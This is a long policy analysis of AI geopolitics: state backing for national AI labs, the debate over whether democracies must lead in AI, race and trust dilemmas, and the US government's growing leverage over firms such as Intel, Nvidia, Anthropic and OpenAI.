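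Bego argues that military spending could help firms like this one catch up. Silicon Valley grew out of defense contracts, and European governments are now spending heavily on weapons and software. But start-ups work with much smaller sums than the American labs. Defense start-ups in the United States and Europe together raised an estimated $7.7 billion in venture capital from January to October 2025. A year later, OpenAI was reportedly discussing a single round of about three times as much. An army contract cannot pay for a frontier training run, though it can keep a French lab in business and give it demanding users.

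### G42 and Cohere

G42 is closer to the state than Mistral is. Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed al Nahyan, who controls it, is the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother. G42 leads the country's main AI project and obtained its chips through an agreement between governments, which requires it to keep its distance from Chinese technology. It therefore meets the criteria for selection, support and service, but evidence of protection from domestic rivals is harder to find.

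The UAE government has so much influence over G42 that the company resembles a state-owned one. But the US government decides how many advanced chips G42 may buy and on what conditions, and it monitors whether the company meets them. The UAE therefore needs US permission for its own AI company to grow as planned.

Canada has done less for Cohere, a Toronto company that makes language models for businesses. In December 2024 the federal government committed up to C$240 million to help Cohere buy computing power from a new data center in Canada, though the center relied on an American company, CoreWeave, to run it. In August 2025 the government and Cohere agreed to explore uses of its models in the public service. Canada has therefore selected and supported Cohere, but there is little sign that it has protected the company from rivals, that Cohere has given up business for reasons of state,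 or that officials have changed its decisions.

China's labs, such as DeepSeek, operate under a government that promotes them and also restricts which foreign chips they can import.

### Competing blocs or more choice?

Bego expects this kind of backing to divide the market. As labs work more closely with their own governments and armies, foreign governments trust them less and look for suppliers of their own. The US and Chinese governments try to defend their companies' sales, which causes more friction. Over time, countries could settle into politically aligned blocs whose AI systems do not work together. A company selling in several blocs would have to run a separate system in each. Bego advises firms to rehearse the sudden loss of a whole market.

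She calls her conclusions "inevitably speculative," and the paper also includes the main argument against them. More suppliers would give customers a wider range of products, bring in new ideas and money, and make everyone less dependent on a few firms in two countries. Smaller countries might do well if investors tire of funding ever more expensive frontier models. Attention could then shift to cheaper open models that are good enough for most work, and to using AI across the economy, where being at the frontier matters less.

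The reply works best for buyers who can combine products from different countries. A hospital that can run a French model on American chips, and later replace the model with a Canadian one, benefits from every new supplier, but one that has to take all five layers from a single bloc chooses once and is then as locked in as before. Suppliers confined to one bloc might also stay too small to be efficient, like the European telecommunications makers in Krugman's example.

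The American export program began with complete packages, but since November 30, 2026, consortia have been able to apply with only the layers a deal requires. The program bars Chinese companies from joining a consortium, though a consortium only has to disclose any hardware from a Chinese supplier. The exception for foreign champions also leaves room for a local model, and how often Commerce grants it will matter a good deal to companies like Mistral.

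Countries without a lab of their own may also have to accept political terms when they choose a supplier. The UAE had been buying from both the United States and China. To get the American chips it wanted, it had to promise to give up its AI ties with China.

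## How sound is the argument that democracies must lead in AI?

Frontier labs expect AI to become powerful enough to determine which countries dominate the world, and they want democracies to have it first. This is part of how they defend their Pentagon work, data centers and deals abroad, although OpenAI began with a different worry.

### How the labs' position changed

OpenAI's 2018 Charter, a statement of principles, names no country. In it, OpenAI promised to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. It defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. OpenAI feared that developers would race each other and neglect safety, so it promised that if a careful project with similar values came close to AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and help it. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even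 chance of the project succeeding within two years.

In OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (May 2023), Altman and two co-founders proposed an international body like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. The body would inspect and audit any AI project above a certain size and could restrict the use of its systems. They also suggested that the leading developers might agree to limit how much AI could improve each year.

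Altman took a different line in the Washington Post on July 25, 2024. He wrote that either the United States and its allies would spread AI's benefits or authoritarian states would use AI to extend their power, and that there was "no third option." *Sam Altman issues call to arms to ensure ‘democratic AI’ will defeat* (Ma, 2024) lists his four requests: better security, far more data centers and power plants, a policy on exports and foreign investment, and new institutions to set global norms. GZERO Media, in *What Sam Altman wants from Washington*, also detected an undertone that Washington should trust the industry to regulate itself.

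The argument was already familiar in Washington. As Sitaraman and Pascal recount, the National Security Commission on AI warned in 2021 that the United States would probably lose its lead to China within a decade unless it acted. In December 2024, Zelikow, Cuéllar and colleagues urged the country to work with its allies to secure a "democratic advantage" in frontier AI in *Defense Against the AI Dark Arts*. Eric Schmidt, who had chaired the commission, co-wrote the paper.

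Amodei published his version in October 2024, in the essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He proposed that a coalition of democracies seek "a clear advantage (even just a temporary one)" in powerful AI, a passage Tegmark quotes in *The AGI Entente Delusion*. The coalition would then offer its adversaries a share of AI's benefits if they gave up competing with democracies. *Amodei's AI Plan To Democratize China* quotes him invoking Atoms for Peace, the 1950s American program that offered other countries civilian nuclear technology.

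Google followed on February 4, 2025, with a statement that dropped its rule against weapons work. In it, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and his colleague James Manyika wrote that democracies should lead in AI, guided by values like freedom, equality and respect for human rights. In March OpenAI warned the White House of "a Chinese Communist Party determined to overtake us by 2030." Google's submission described a "global AI competition" that policy would decide. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) quotes both submissions. OpenAI also used the Chinese threat to argue that American labs should be free to train on copyrighted work.

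The two companies' language then diverged. In *Our principles*, published in April, Altman (2026) contrasted a future in which a few companies control superintelligence with one in which power is spread among people. He did not mention a rival country. Euronews (2026) noted that the new principles also left out the promise to step aside for a safer project. In June, OpenAI (2026) published a policy agenda that gives democracies an "essential role" and says policymakers should consider international governance bodies, but does not mention China.

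China remained central to Anthropic's argument. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei put the Chinese Communist Party first among the actors who might use AI to seize power. He called substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable" because authoritarian countries would carry on, and described himself as a skeptic about most kinds of international cooperation on AI. By September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he was asking companies to coordinate on the pace of progress and calling for global cooperation.

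OpenAI and Anthropic kept insisting that they had to be at the frontier themselves, even as the competitor they feared changed from a careless developer to an authoritarian state. OpenAI wrote in 2018 that advocating for safety would not be enough unless it also had leading technology, and in 2023 that stopping superintelligence might require a global surveillance regime. Amodei argued in 2026 that if one company didn't build powerful AI, others would do so nearly as fast.

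Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) compares the different remedies that the three labs' leaders proposed in July 2026. Hassabis wanted an industry-funded standards body, overseen by the federal government, to test models before release. Amodei wanted mandatory safety tests and tighter controls on chips and on distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a better one. Altman wanted the government to have tools for slowing AI in an emergency. Google and OpenAI also signed a letter supporting open-weight models. That is hard to reconcile with keeping powerful AI away from authoritarian states, which can download such models as easily as anyone else.

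The argument depends on four claims: whoever leads in AI gains a large and lasting advantage, democracies would use that advantage better, a lead for American labs is a lead for democracy, and keeping the lead takes speed and government support. A reader can accept some of these and still reject the conclusion.

### Would the leader gain a lasting advantage?

Amodei's main reason for thinking that democracies must lead in AI is that AI can help build better AI. A lab uses its best model to design the next one, which speeds up work on the model after that, so the leader could pull further ahead with each generation. In his June 2026 essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei imagines a nation with 100 million AI "geniuses" that assigns 10 million to weapons research, 10 million to building drones, 10 million to intelligence, and so on. A country three years behind might then resemble medieval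 swordsmen facing World War II Marines.

Epoch AI estimated that Chinese labs have been behind by an average of seven months, not three years. Abiri argues that no lead in AI lasts, because software spreads so easily. He notes that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from nine percent to two percent in thirteen months. Those figures come from a ranking in which people vote for the better of two chatbot answers, so they may miss differences on hard technical work. But in July 2026 a Chinese company released Kimi K3, an open-weight model that Axios described as reaching frontier-level performance.

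Amodei could reply that a short lag will matter more once AI speeds up research. If progress became five times as fast, a lab seven months behind would trail by as much progress as now takes 35 months. But this reply assumes that the follower can't catch up by copying. A leader that sells access to its best model lets competitors distill it, and stolen weights would close the gap at once.

A lead in chips should last longer than a lead in models, because factories are much harder to copy than software. Amodei put China several years behind the United States in producing frontier chips in quantity. A lasting American advantage is therefore plausible if it depends mostly on computing power, but doubtful if it depends on having the best model. Even a brief lead could be decisive if the leader used it to disable a rival's defenses, though that is a frightening plan.

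### Would democracies use the advantage better?

Dictators today need many people to carry out their orders, and some refuse. Amodei fears that AI will remove this limit. A model could read everyone's messages and list the people who disagree with the government, and a drone would fire on a crowd if ordered to. China already runs a high-tech surveillance state and has used AI to repress the Uyghurs. Democracies have courts, elections and a free press to restrain such abuses.

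Amodei recognizes that AI could also let a democratic government act without willing soldiers and officials. He ranks democracies with advanced AI second on his list of threats, above autocracies that merely host large data centers, and notes that safeguards are eroding in some democracies. He would let democracies use AI for defense in every way except those that would make them more like their autocratic adversaries. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon over domestic surveillance was partly about whether a supplier could hold the government to such a limit.

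A critic at Current Affairs calls this division of the world into good democracies and bad autocracies "shockingly simplistic," citing recent American military action abroad. The criticism has some force because elections protect a government's own voters much better than they protect foreigners, such as people in Tehran, who have no say in choosing the government of either the United States or China.

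The claim is comparative, however, so examples of American misconduct don't refute it. Most people would probably still rather overwhelming power belonged to a country whose voters can remove its leader. But this preference depends on democratic safeguards surviving powerful AI. In June Amodei proposed several new ones, including a ban on the domestic use of fully autonomous weapons and a right for citizens facing government action to use AI as capable as the government's.

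### Is a lead for American labs a lead for democracy?

American labs operate under laws that an elected legislature can change, and courts can enforce those laws against the government as well as the labs. Anthropic sued the Pentagon and won one of its two cases, while a Chinese lab would be very unlikely to sue the People's Liberation Army.

In 2024, Altman presented a choice between an American future and an authoritarian one. Sitaraman and Pascal object that this framing implied that companies like his protect democracy, and that it left out the possibility of publicly owned AI. The labs' leaders have since conceded much of this. Amodei puts AI companies fourth on his list of threats, though he admits this is awkward for him to say as the head of one. In June he compared the danger to the East India Company, which acquired many of the powers of a state. In his April principles, Altman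 treats control by a few companies as the outcome to avoid. On that view, OpenAI's success would help democracy only if something outside the company limited how it could use that success.

American policy does not sort countries by how democratic they are. The November 2026 chip rule restricts sales to Brazil, a democracy, while the Commerce Department has authorized large sales to three Gulf monarchies. These decisions are easier to explain as a way to keep chips from China and win over useful partners than as an effort to build a coalition of democracies.

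### Does staying ahead require speed?

Altman wrote in 2024 that authoritarian governments would spend enormous sums to catch up and overtake the United States. If so, the labs have a good case for help with things they can't easily arrange for themselves, such as power lines and permits.

The argument is weaker when officials use it to oppose safety rules. Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris in February 2025 that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry just as it was taking off. Abiri uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that countries must give up safety oversight to win the race. He argues that clear rules often help innovation by reducing uncertainty, as environmental standards did for the electric-car makers Tesla and BYD. Much of the research he cites on this point concerns environmental regulation, so it provides little evidence of how long a safety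 test would delay an AI model.

A better objection, which follows from Amodei's own plan, is that the argument for democratic leadership supports chip controls more directly than it supports developing AI quickly. He wants to deny China chips so that democracies have more time to build AI carefully. If controls kept China 24 months behind, American labs could spend six months on extra testing and still be 18 months ahead. With a seven-month lead, the same testing would leave them only one month ahead.

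Both labs now accept federal testing. In June Amodei called for mandatory tests by outside experts and for the government to have the power to block dangerous models, as aviation regulators can ground an aircraft. OpenAI supports requiring a federal center to evaluate the most capable models, but wants the federal rules to override state laws on the same risks.

### The case against racing

In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh warned that talk of a race can do harm whether or not a race is under way. It encourages developers to skimp on safety and makes other countries look like enemies instead of possible partners. It can also start a race, because a government that hears its rival is speeding up AI development has a reason to do the same. OpenAI made a similar point about competing developers in its Charter the same year.

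In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), Ó hÉigeartaigh questioned whether China is racing for the same goal. He found little good evidence that its leaders are rushing to build superintelligence, and more evidence that they want to use AI across the economy. Altman had cited China's plan to lead the world in AI by 2030, but a government can want the largest AI industry without expecting one model to determine the balance of power.

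One reply is that Beijing's goals could change. DeepSeek's founder has said that he is pursuing AGI, and Beijing could back such a lab as soon as its leaders decided that AGI mattered. The danger Amodei describes would also arise if China reached powerful AI without setting out to win a race. But if Beijing has not yet chosen to race, American statements that a race is under way could help persuade it to do so.

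Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman go further in *The Manhattan Trap*. They accept, for the sake of argument, that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, but argue that this is a reason not to race. A rival that saw the advantage coming might attack before the leader gained it. The winner might lose control of a system built in a hurry. Even if the system obeyed, whoever commanded it could overthrow democracy at home. Tegmark puts the objection about losing control more bluntly, writing that in a race with China "the only winners will be machines."

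Katzke and Futerman describe the situation as a trust dilemma, which differs from the prisoners' dilemma in Krugman's account of trade. The invented numbers below illustrate the difference, and higher numbers are better for America.

| What the two countries do | America's payoff in a prisoners' dilemma | America's payoff in a trust dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 3 | 5 |
| America races, China holds back | 5 | 3 |
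| Both race | 1 | 1 |
| America holds back, China races | 0 | 0 |

In the prisoners' dilemma, America does better by racing whatever China does, but in the trust dilemma it does better by racing only if China also races. Winning alone is worth less than joint restraint in the trust dilemma because the winner could still lose control of its own system. With these payoffs, America should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-three chance that China will too.

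Much of the dispute therefore depends on how likely a leading lab is to keep control of what it builds. If the risk of losing control is small, winning alone is again the best outcome and America is back in the prisoners' dilemma. Amodei takes the risk seriously but thinks careful developers have a good chance of managing it if they have time. Katzke and Futerman doubt that a race would leave developers any time to do so.

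The two sides also disagree about whether countries could check each other's restraint. Amodei wrote in January that there was no meaningful way to enforce an agreement. In 2023, OpenAI proposed an AI agency modeled on the nuclear agency and suggested that tracking chips and electricity could make it workable. Quartz pointed out at the time that the nuclear agency had a mixed record. North Korea expelled its inspectors and left the agency in 1994, and by 2019 the agency was struggling to keep up with inspections. OpenAI may be right about tracking in the long run, but at present nobody knows how many Nvidia chips smugglers have taken into China.

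More than 1,200 employees of frontier labs signed a petition in July 2026 asking Washington to help create international tools for slowing AI if it begins to advance beyond human control. Altman told reporters that OpenAI researchers helped shape the petition, according to Axios. People who disagree about whether the United States should race China on AI can still support this request, because working verification tools would make an agreement with China possible without committing the United States to one.

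### Gulf money and Chinese customers

In July 2025 Wired published a leaked message in which Amodei told his staff that Anthropic would seek investment from the United Arab Emirates and Qatar. The company had reportedly turned down Saudi money in 2024 on national security grounds. Amodei admitted that the plan would probably enrich "dictators" and said he was not thrilled about it. But the region had perhaps $100 billion or more to invest, and he thought Anthropic would find it much harder to stay at the frontier without some of it. He concluded that "No bad person should ever benefit from our success" was a difficult principle on which to run a business.

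Amodei distinguished between taking a fund's money and giving its government power over AI. He remained worried about large data centers in the Gulf, and in January 2026 he warned that a non-democratic host could seize the machines and use the AI running on them. The distinction is real, because a shareholder without a board seat can't copy a model. But a company that expects to need more money has a reason to keep its investors happy, even if they hold no formal power.

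In September 2025, Anthropic stopped selling to businesses majority-owned by Chinese companies, even if they operate elsewhere, such as in Singapore. That same month, the sovereign wealth fund of Qatar, a monarchy, joined a new investment in Anthropic. Amodei can defend both decisions by saying that China could overtake the United States in AI and Qatar can't, but that argument is about which countries are dangerous rivals and only partly about democracy.

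OpenAI's conduct is harder to reconcile with its words. It launched OpenAI for Countries with a promise to spread "democratic AI," but the first project, Stargate UAE, is in a federation of monarchies whose citizens can't vote their rulers out. OpenAI can answer that the US government supported the deal and that the Emirates had been willing to buy from China instead. On that reading, "democratic" describes the country the technology comes from, but Altman's 2024 article warned about how governments would use it. Emirati officials could use either an American or a Chinese model to monitor dissidents.

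### Conviction or salesmanship?

The Decoder reported that critics of Amodei's January essay accused Anthropic of stoking fear to limit competition. Others pointed to the company's Pentagon contract and its partnership with Palantir. Quartz read the essay as partly "a positioning statement." An argument can be sound even if the person making it profits from it, but motive matters to officials because they rely on the labs for much of what they know about AI and have to decide how far to trust them.

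Anthropic's stated beliefs are easier to credit because it gave up business with Chinese-linked customers and later risked far more by refusing the Pentagon's terms. Its public disagreements with the administration before 2026 are weaker evidence, because Amodei wrote that the company's valuation had risen more than sixfold in the year it was speaking out. The charge that Anthropic wants rules to hold back smaller competitors also fits its record poorly, since two of the state laws it supported, in California and New York, exempt companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue.

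We can also judge whether a company believes its own argument by looking at where it stops applying it. OpenAI cited the Chinese threat when it wanted more data centers, easier exports to allies and access to copyrighted material, all of which would have increased its profits. A sincere believer would want some of the same things, so this doesn't prove insincerity. Better evidence of sincerity would be OpenAI giving up a large sale because the buyer was undemocratic, or supporting a limit on its own growth that its American competitors did not have to accept.

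Private documents can help too. The Gulf message counts somewhat in Amodei's favor, because he described the same dangers to his staff as he did in public and admitted that the decision was uncomfortable. But he also put Anthropic's place at the frontier ahead of his discomfort, as a skeptic would predict.

Contracts with foreign governments would be more informative than further essays. OpenAI could publish the terms on which Emirati ministries use ChatGPT, including whether they may use it to track critics and whether OpenAI would cut them off for doing so. Anthropic could publish the rights attached to its Gulf investors' shares.

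## Who has gained power over whom, the government or the firms?

The US government has gained more direct power over AI companies than they have gained over it, because it has changed particular decisions inside them. Between August 2025 and December 2026, it became Intel's largest shareholder, restricted exports of two Anthropic models, and helped bring back Nvidia's chief executive after he had resigned. AI companies and their investors meanwhile put far more money into lobbying and elections. The government changed company decisions mostly by giving or withholding grants, licenses and assurances that the companies needed. Its shares give it less authority than their size suggests.

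### How the government came to own a tenth of Intel

Intel makes advanced chips in its own American factories, unlike Nvidia, which relies on TSMC in Taiwan. In August 2025, Intel agreed to sell the government a 9.9 percent stake for $8.9 billion, or 433.3 million shares at $20.47 each. The government paid with money it had already awarded to Intel: $5.7 billion in grants under the CHIPS and Science Act and $3.2 billion from Secure Enclave, a program to supply the military with trusted chips. The government also dropped the profit-sharing and repayment terms attached to an earlier grant of $2.2 billion.

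Trump said the United States had "paid nothing" for the shares. The government paid $8.9 billion, but it had already promised Intel that money, so the shares came at the expense of Intel's other investors, who were left with a smaller part of the company.

The investment has risen in value on paper, from $36 billion in April 2026, according to The Business Times' *Trump administration weighs taking Nvidia stake*, to $67 billion by July, according to Artvoice's *OpenAI Has Proposed Giving The US Government A 5% Stake*. But the government can still lose money on such investments, as it did when it lost roughly $10 billion on General Motors, according to OPB's *Intel agrees to give US government $8.9B stake in its company* (2025).

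Owning shares is only one of several rights an investor can have, and the government has few of the others at Intel.

| Right | What it allows | What the government holds |
|---|---|---|
| Shareholding | A gain when the company's value rises, and any dividends | 9.9 percent of Intel |
| Vote | A say in choosing directors and approving mergers | At Intel, a promise to vote with the board, with limited exceptions |
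| Board seat | A part in the board's decisions and access to its papers | None at Intel |
| Golden share | A veto over certain decisions, whatever the size of the holding | One at US Steel |
| Warrant | The option to buy more shares later at a fixed price | Another 5 percent of Intel at $20 a share, if Intel gives up majority ownership of its foundry |

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told CNBC that the government would hold non-voting shares, but Intel's statement describes shares with votes, which the government has pledged to cast with the board. The pledge protects Intel's management from its other owners. If every share voted, investors trying to overrule the board would need more than half of all the shares. They could find them only among the 90.1 percent that the government doesn't own, so they would need about 55.5 percent of those. Intel told investors that the government's holding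 "reduces the voting and other governance rights of stockholders," according to TechRepublic's *US Government Secures 10% Stake in Intel in an Unprecedented Deal*.

The warrant gives the government its strongest hold over a future decision. Some owners might one day prefer to sell the foundry, Intel's chipmaking business. At Artvoice's July valuation, about $155 a share, the right to buy 5 percent of the company at $20 a share would have been worth roughly $30 billion, at the other shareholders' expense. An Intel board would hesitate to sell the factories on those terms, even though no government official would have a vote on the sale.

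### What Intel's board heard from the Commerce Department

In March 2026, an Intel shareholder sued the company's directors, Lutnick and the Commerce Department in a Delaware court. The *Verified Stockholder Derivative Complaint* (2026) draws on internal Intel documents that the shareholder had obtained under Delaware law, some of which have since become public. *USA Inc. could become Nvidia's next big shareholder* (Primack, 2026) reports that, according to papers prepared for Intel's board, a Commerce Department lawyer warned Intel's finance chief not to make the "mistake of thinking that this is a negotiation," because the president expected to announce a deal on these terms. The papers also say that refusal would have consequences, and that the board should consider the benefits of having a friend in the administration, including help with customers.

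The lawyer was David Shapiro, according to The Daily Beast's *Trump Team's Secret Ultimatum Exposed in Court*, which relies on documents obtained by WIRED. He acknowledged that the board could reject the offer but said he could not predict what would follow. Trump had publicly demanded that Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, resign over his past investments in China.

Intel's lawyers dispute the lawsuit's version and say the company negotiated a deal that benefited both sides. The full notes of the meetings remain under seal at Intel's request. But the board papers are better evidence than anything either side has written since, because Intel's own people prepared them before there was a lawsuit. If the papers are accurate, the government used grants Intel was counting on and a public attack on its chief executive to change a major decision at the company before it owned any Intel shares.

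### Forty-one companies

The Intel stake is by far the largest of many such investments. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, counted stakes in 41 companies during Trump's second term, according to CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*. In a February analysis, the Center for Strategic and International Studies put the money committed at about $10 billion, most of it for Intel.

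The terms vary. The Energy Department let Lithium Americas, a mining developer, postpone loan payments in exchange for warrants on 5 percent of the company. The Pentagon agreed to pay $35.6 million for 10 percent of Trilogy Metals, another mining developer. In May 2026, the Commerce Department arranged $2.013 billion in grants for IBM, the chipmaker GlobalFoundries and seven other companies working on quantum computing, and will receive shares in return.

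Tad DeHaven of Cato objects that the government is supposed to be a referee. An agency that owns part of one mining company may favor that company's permit application over a competitor's. DeHaven describes an incentive for favoritism but no proven case of it. He also points out that Trump made these investments without asking Congress, whereas Congress authorized the 2008 bank rescue. The best defense of the program is that private investors may neglect a mine or magnet factory that the country would badly need in a war. That defense fits Lithium Americas much better than frontier labs, which have had little trouble finding investors.

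### OpenAI's offer of 5 percent

Sam Altman proposed giving the US government 5 percent of OpenAI, according to a Financial Times report that Avcioglu (2026) summarizes in *OpenAI proposes 5% stake for US government amid Washington pressure*. The stake would have been worth $42.6 billion at the $852 billion valuation from OpenAI's March funding round. Altman also suggested that Anthropic, Google and Meta give up stakes of the same size, and that a public fund hold them all.

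He had first raised the idea with the administration in early 2025. OpenAI published a version of it in April 2026, calling for a "public wealth fund" that would share the gains from AI with every citizen. One model is the Alaska Permanent Fund, which invests state wealth and pays residents a yearly dividend, according to Eastern Eye's *Why OpenAI wants the US government to own a £31.9 billion stake*.

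The dividend from OpenAI alone would be small. The country has about 130 million households, so $42.6 billion comes to around $330 for each. A fund that paid out 4 percent of its value a year would send each household about $13. Stakes in the other companies and further growth at OpenAI would increase that amount.

Senator Bernie Sanders wanted the government to take 50 percent of companies like OpenAI and Anthropic. Half of OpenAI would have been worth $426 billion, and with ordinary voting rights it would have let the government block anything that needed a majority of shareholders. Trump said that on the economics he and Sanders "aren't that far apart," as Deutscher (2026) reports in *US government could take stakes in major AI companies*. Both agreed that the public should own part of these companies, but in Trump's version the companies would give "pieces" to the public, making Americans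 their partners. A company's leaders would stay in charge if it donated 5 percent, but not if the government took half.

The reports present Altman's proposal as a way to ease political pressure on OpenAI, and Artvoice reads it as asking the government to be "a partner, not a regulator." This reading has some merit, because a safety rule that reduced OpenAI's value by a tenth would cost the public fund $4.26 billion and shrink every household's dividend. The loss would be tiny relative to the federal budget, but voters might notice the smaller dividend. Because the fund would hold equal percentages of all the big labs, it would give officials little reason to favor OpenAI over Anthropic and more reason to regulate both lightly.

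The offer has had no publicly known result. Carrying it out would probably require an act of Congress, and a person familiar with the matter said in July that the administration and Anthropic had not discussed a stake.

### Models the government held back

When the Financial Times reported the offer, officials had just shown that they could make a lab cut off access to its models without owning any of the company. In June 2026, Anthropic disabled access to Fable and Mythos, its most advanced models, to comply with a government export control directive. On June 30, the company said the government had cleared it to restore access after it took steps to satisfy officials' safety concerns. Eastern Eye reports that Anthropic had agreed to additional security measures.

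The export directive threatened far more of Anthropic's business than the company's exclusion from Pentagon work did, because an export order can interrupt sales to ordinary businesses. A lab delivers its models over the internet, and if it cannot be certain where every user is or who employs them, it may find it safest to shut off everyone, including domestic customers whom the order need not affect.

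The government also held up the release of OpenAI's GPT-5.6, according to Artvoice. It is unclear whether officials ordered the delay or OpenAI agreed to a request. A company may lawfully refuse a request, but it would be reluctant to if it knew an export directive could follow.

These interventions changed when customers could use the models and, in Anthropic's case, the security around them. It is hard for outsiders to judge whether they reduced any danger, because the public doesn't know exactly what worried officials or what Anthropic changed. A secret standard may be unavoidable when the concern is a method for attacking computers. But an official could also use a secret standard to punish a company, so a court or a congressional committee should be able to see it.

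### How Jensen Huang got his job back

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned in November 2026 after reports about his private life raised national security questions. On November 17, he said he would be honored to return if the board wanted him. The chairman, Harvey Jones, told investors that the board did not intend to bring him back.

Over the following weekend, the White House tried to change the board's mind. Vice President JD Vance consulted Attorney General Todd Blanche and then told directors that the government did not see Huang as a security risk, according to The New Republic's *Trump Sent Vance to Save Jensen Huang's Butt*. Vance also offered to make officials available to the board, Mollman and Feldman report, citing Huang's later testimony. Trump publicly called for Huang's return on Sunday, November 22, and the board unanimously reinstated Huang the next day.

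Nvidia announced that its board had "received input from senior levels of the United States government" and was therefore confident that Jensen Huang's return posed no national security risk (Nolan, 2026, *Nvidia board votes unanimously to reinstate Jensen Huang*). Trump told CNBC more bluntly that the board "decided to do what we wanted them to do." Asked whether he had called in to the meeting, he said that "basically, I was represented at the board," according to The Straits Times' *Trump tapped Vance as emissary to Nvidia board to ease concerns*.

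Presidents like to take credit, and the directors were also under other pressure. Nvidia's shares had fallen sharply, and employees, investors and Elon Musk wanted Huang back. On the day he returned, the shares closed up more than 31 percent. Dan Ives, an investment analyst, thought the board "had no choice." The board might eventually have given in without hearing from the government, but only the government could answer the directors' security question, and they cited its answer when they explained their decision. The White House therefore probably determined the timing of Huang's return, and may have determined whether he returned at all.

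Nvidia also had influence over the White House. Trump spent a weekend getting Huang his job back, partly because so much of the stock market depended on Nvidia. He acknowledged that the market's fall had "probably" influenced him, according to an Associated Press report on Action News Jax. According to Politico's account, summarized in IBTimes UK's *Trump and JD Vance Lobbied NVIDIA to Reinstate Jensen Huang*, he and Vance also valued Huang as a supporter of open-source AI, meaning models that anyone can download and adapt, and the White House wanted American companies to use those instead of Chinese ones.

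Several Republicans objected. Senator John Curtis asked which officials had advised the board and what they had told it. Senator Pete Ricketts insisted that Huang still testify to Congress, which he did on December 3. Kathleen Day, who teaches corporate governance at Johns Hopkins University, said the board had acted to boost the stock in the short term.

Huang testified that Trump had called him twice after he resigned, to ask about his family, and that he did not believe Trump expected anything in return for his help, according to The Korea Times' *Takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's grilling by US senators* (2026). He may well be right, but a favor this large can create an obligation without an explicit demand. Huang now owes his position partly to Trump, whose administration grants the licenses Nvidia wants for selling chips abroad.

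### Could the government buy into Nvidia?

Trump told CNBC on the day of the reinstatement that he would have "loved" to take a stake in Nvidia but worried about legal problems such as insider trading. The next day he told the New York Post it was "probably not too late," as Hindustan Times' *Trump administration eyes Nvidia equity stake amid China chip security concerns* reports. On December 1, Semafor quoted White House officials saying that people should take his comments seriously. He had not raised the idea with Nvidia, and no size, structure or date for a stake has emerged.

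The method used at Intel would not work at Nvidia because, as The Business Times notes, the government had grants to convert into Intel stock and has given Nvidia no equivalent funding. At the closing price on November 23, Nvidia was worth roughly $4 trillion, so a 9.9 percent stake would cost about $400 billion, or 40 times what the government had committed to all its stakes by February. Only Congress could provide that much. Otherwise, the government would have to persuade Nvidia to hand over shares for little or nothing. Primack suggests that Trump has the leverage to try, having already shown that he can push its board around.

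A stake would also create a conflict of interest, because Trump owns tens of millions of dollars of Nvidia shares, according to his financial disclosures. The White House says outside institutions manage his investments independently. This may stop him from choosing when to buy or sell, but he can still know that he owns the shares.

### Can the government compel a lab, or take it over?

In February, Hegseth threatened to use the Defense Production Act against Anthropic. Congress passed the law in 1950, during the Korean War. Its central power lets the president require a company to accept orders needed for national defense and fill them before other customers' orders. A company that willfully disobeys commits a crime. The Pentagon uses this power to give priority ratings to roughly 300,000 orders a year, mostly for ordinary military supplies.

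The Defense Production Act suits a factory that makes the same part for everyone. Suppose the Air Force and an airline both want a company's next 50 engines. A priority rating gives them to the Air Force, and the act protects the company if the airline sues over the delay. The Pentagon already had Claude and wasn't competing with other customers for a scarce supply. Hegseth wanted Anthropic to drop two conditions on Claude's use.

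It is uncertain whether the act reaches that far. Under the Commerce Department's regulations, a supplier may normally reject a priority order if the buyer won't accept its regular terms of sale, or if the order is for something it does not supply. Anthropic could have argued that the two restrictions were regular terms of sale. The government could have replied that the regulations let the Commerce Department direct otherwise, and that national defense comes first. An order to retrain Claude to refuse fewer requests would have been harder to defend, because Anthropic would have had to make a new product. No court has ruled on either point for an AI model.

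The act also lets officials demand information. In October 2023, President Biden used this power to order developers to report on their largest training runs and safety tests. Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office. Requiring a report intrudes much less than forcing a company to redesign its product, and the companies largely complied.

The government would need more than this act to take over a lab. In 1952, President Truman seized the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War, and the Supreme Court ruled that he could not do so without authority from Congress. Even if Congress gave that authority, the Fifth Amendment would require the government to pay for the property it took. At its March valuation, OpenAI alone would have cost $852 billion, or about 85 percent of the Pentagon's budget for 2026. Congress might try to avoid paying by making the labs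 pay a tax in shares, as a version of Sanders's plan could, but the owners would sue.

Some people expect the state to take charge regardless. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* that the government would start some form of its own AI project by 2027 or 2028 because it would not leave superintelligence to start-ups. He imagined the government working with the labs, somewhat as the Pentagon works with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, rather than simply confiscating them.

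Cooperation would matter a great deal, because a lab's most valuable part is its staff, who can resign. When OpenAI's board removed Altman in November 2023, nearly all the employees threatened to leave, and he was back within days. The government could seize OpenAI's existing models and keep running them, as the Pentagon did with its copies of Claude, but it could not order several hundred researchers to come up with good ideas for the next one. It also would not automatically acquire the computers, since companies like Oracle and SB Energy own much of what OpenAI uses.

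Compulsion is best suited to an emergency in which a state needs a model that already exists. Building the next model requires willing employees, which gives the labs some protection that an aluminum smelter would not have. That protection weakens if most employees think the emergency is real and decide to stay.

### Lobbying and campaign money

Federal disclosures show that several AI firms sharply increased their lobbying spending between 2024 and 2025. OpenAI's rose from $1.76 million to about $3 million, Anthropic's from $720,000 to just over $3 million, and Nvidia's from $640,000 to almost $5 million. Meta, which has many concerns besides AI, spent about $26 million in 2025.

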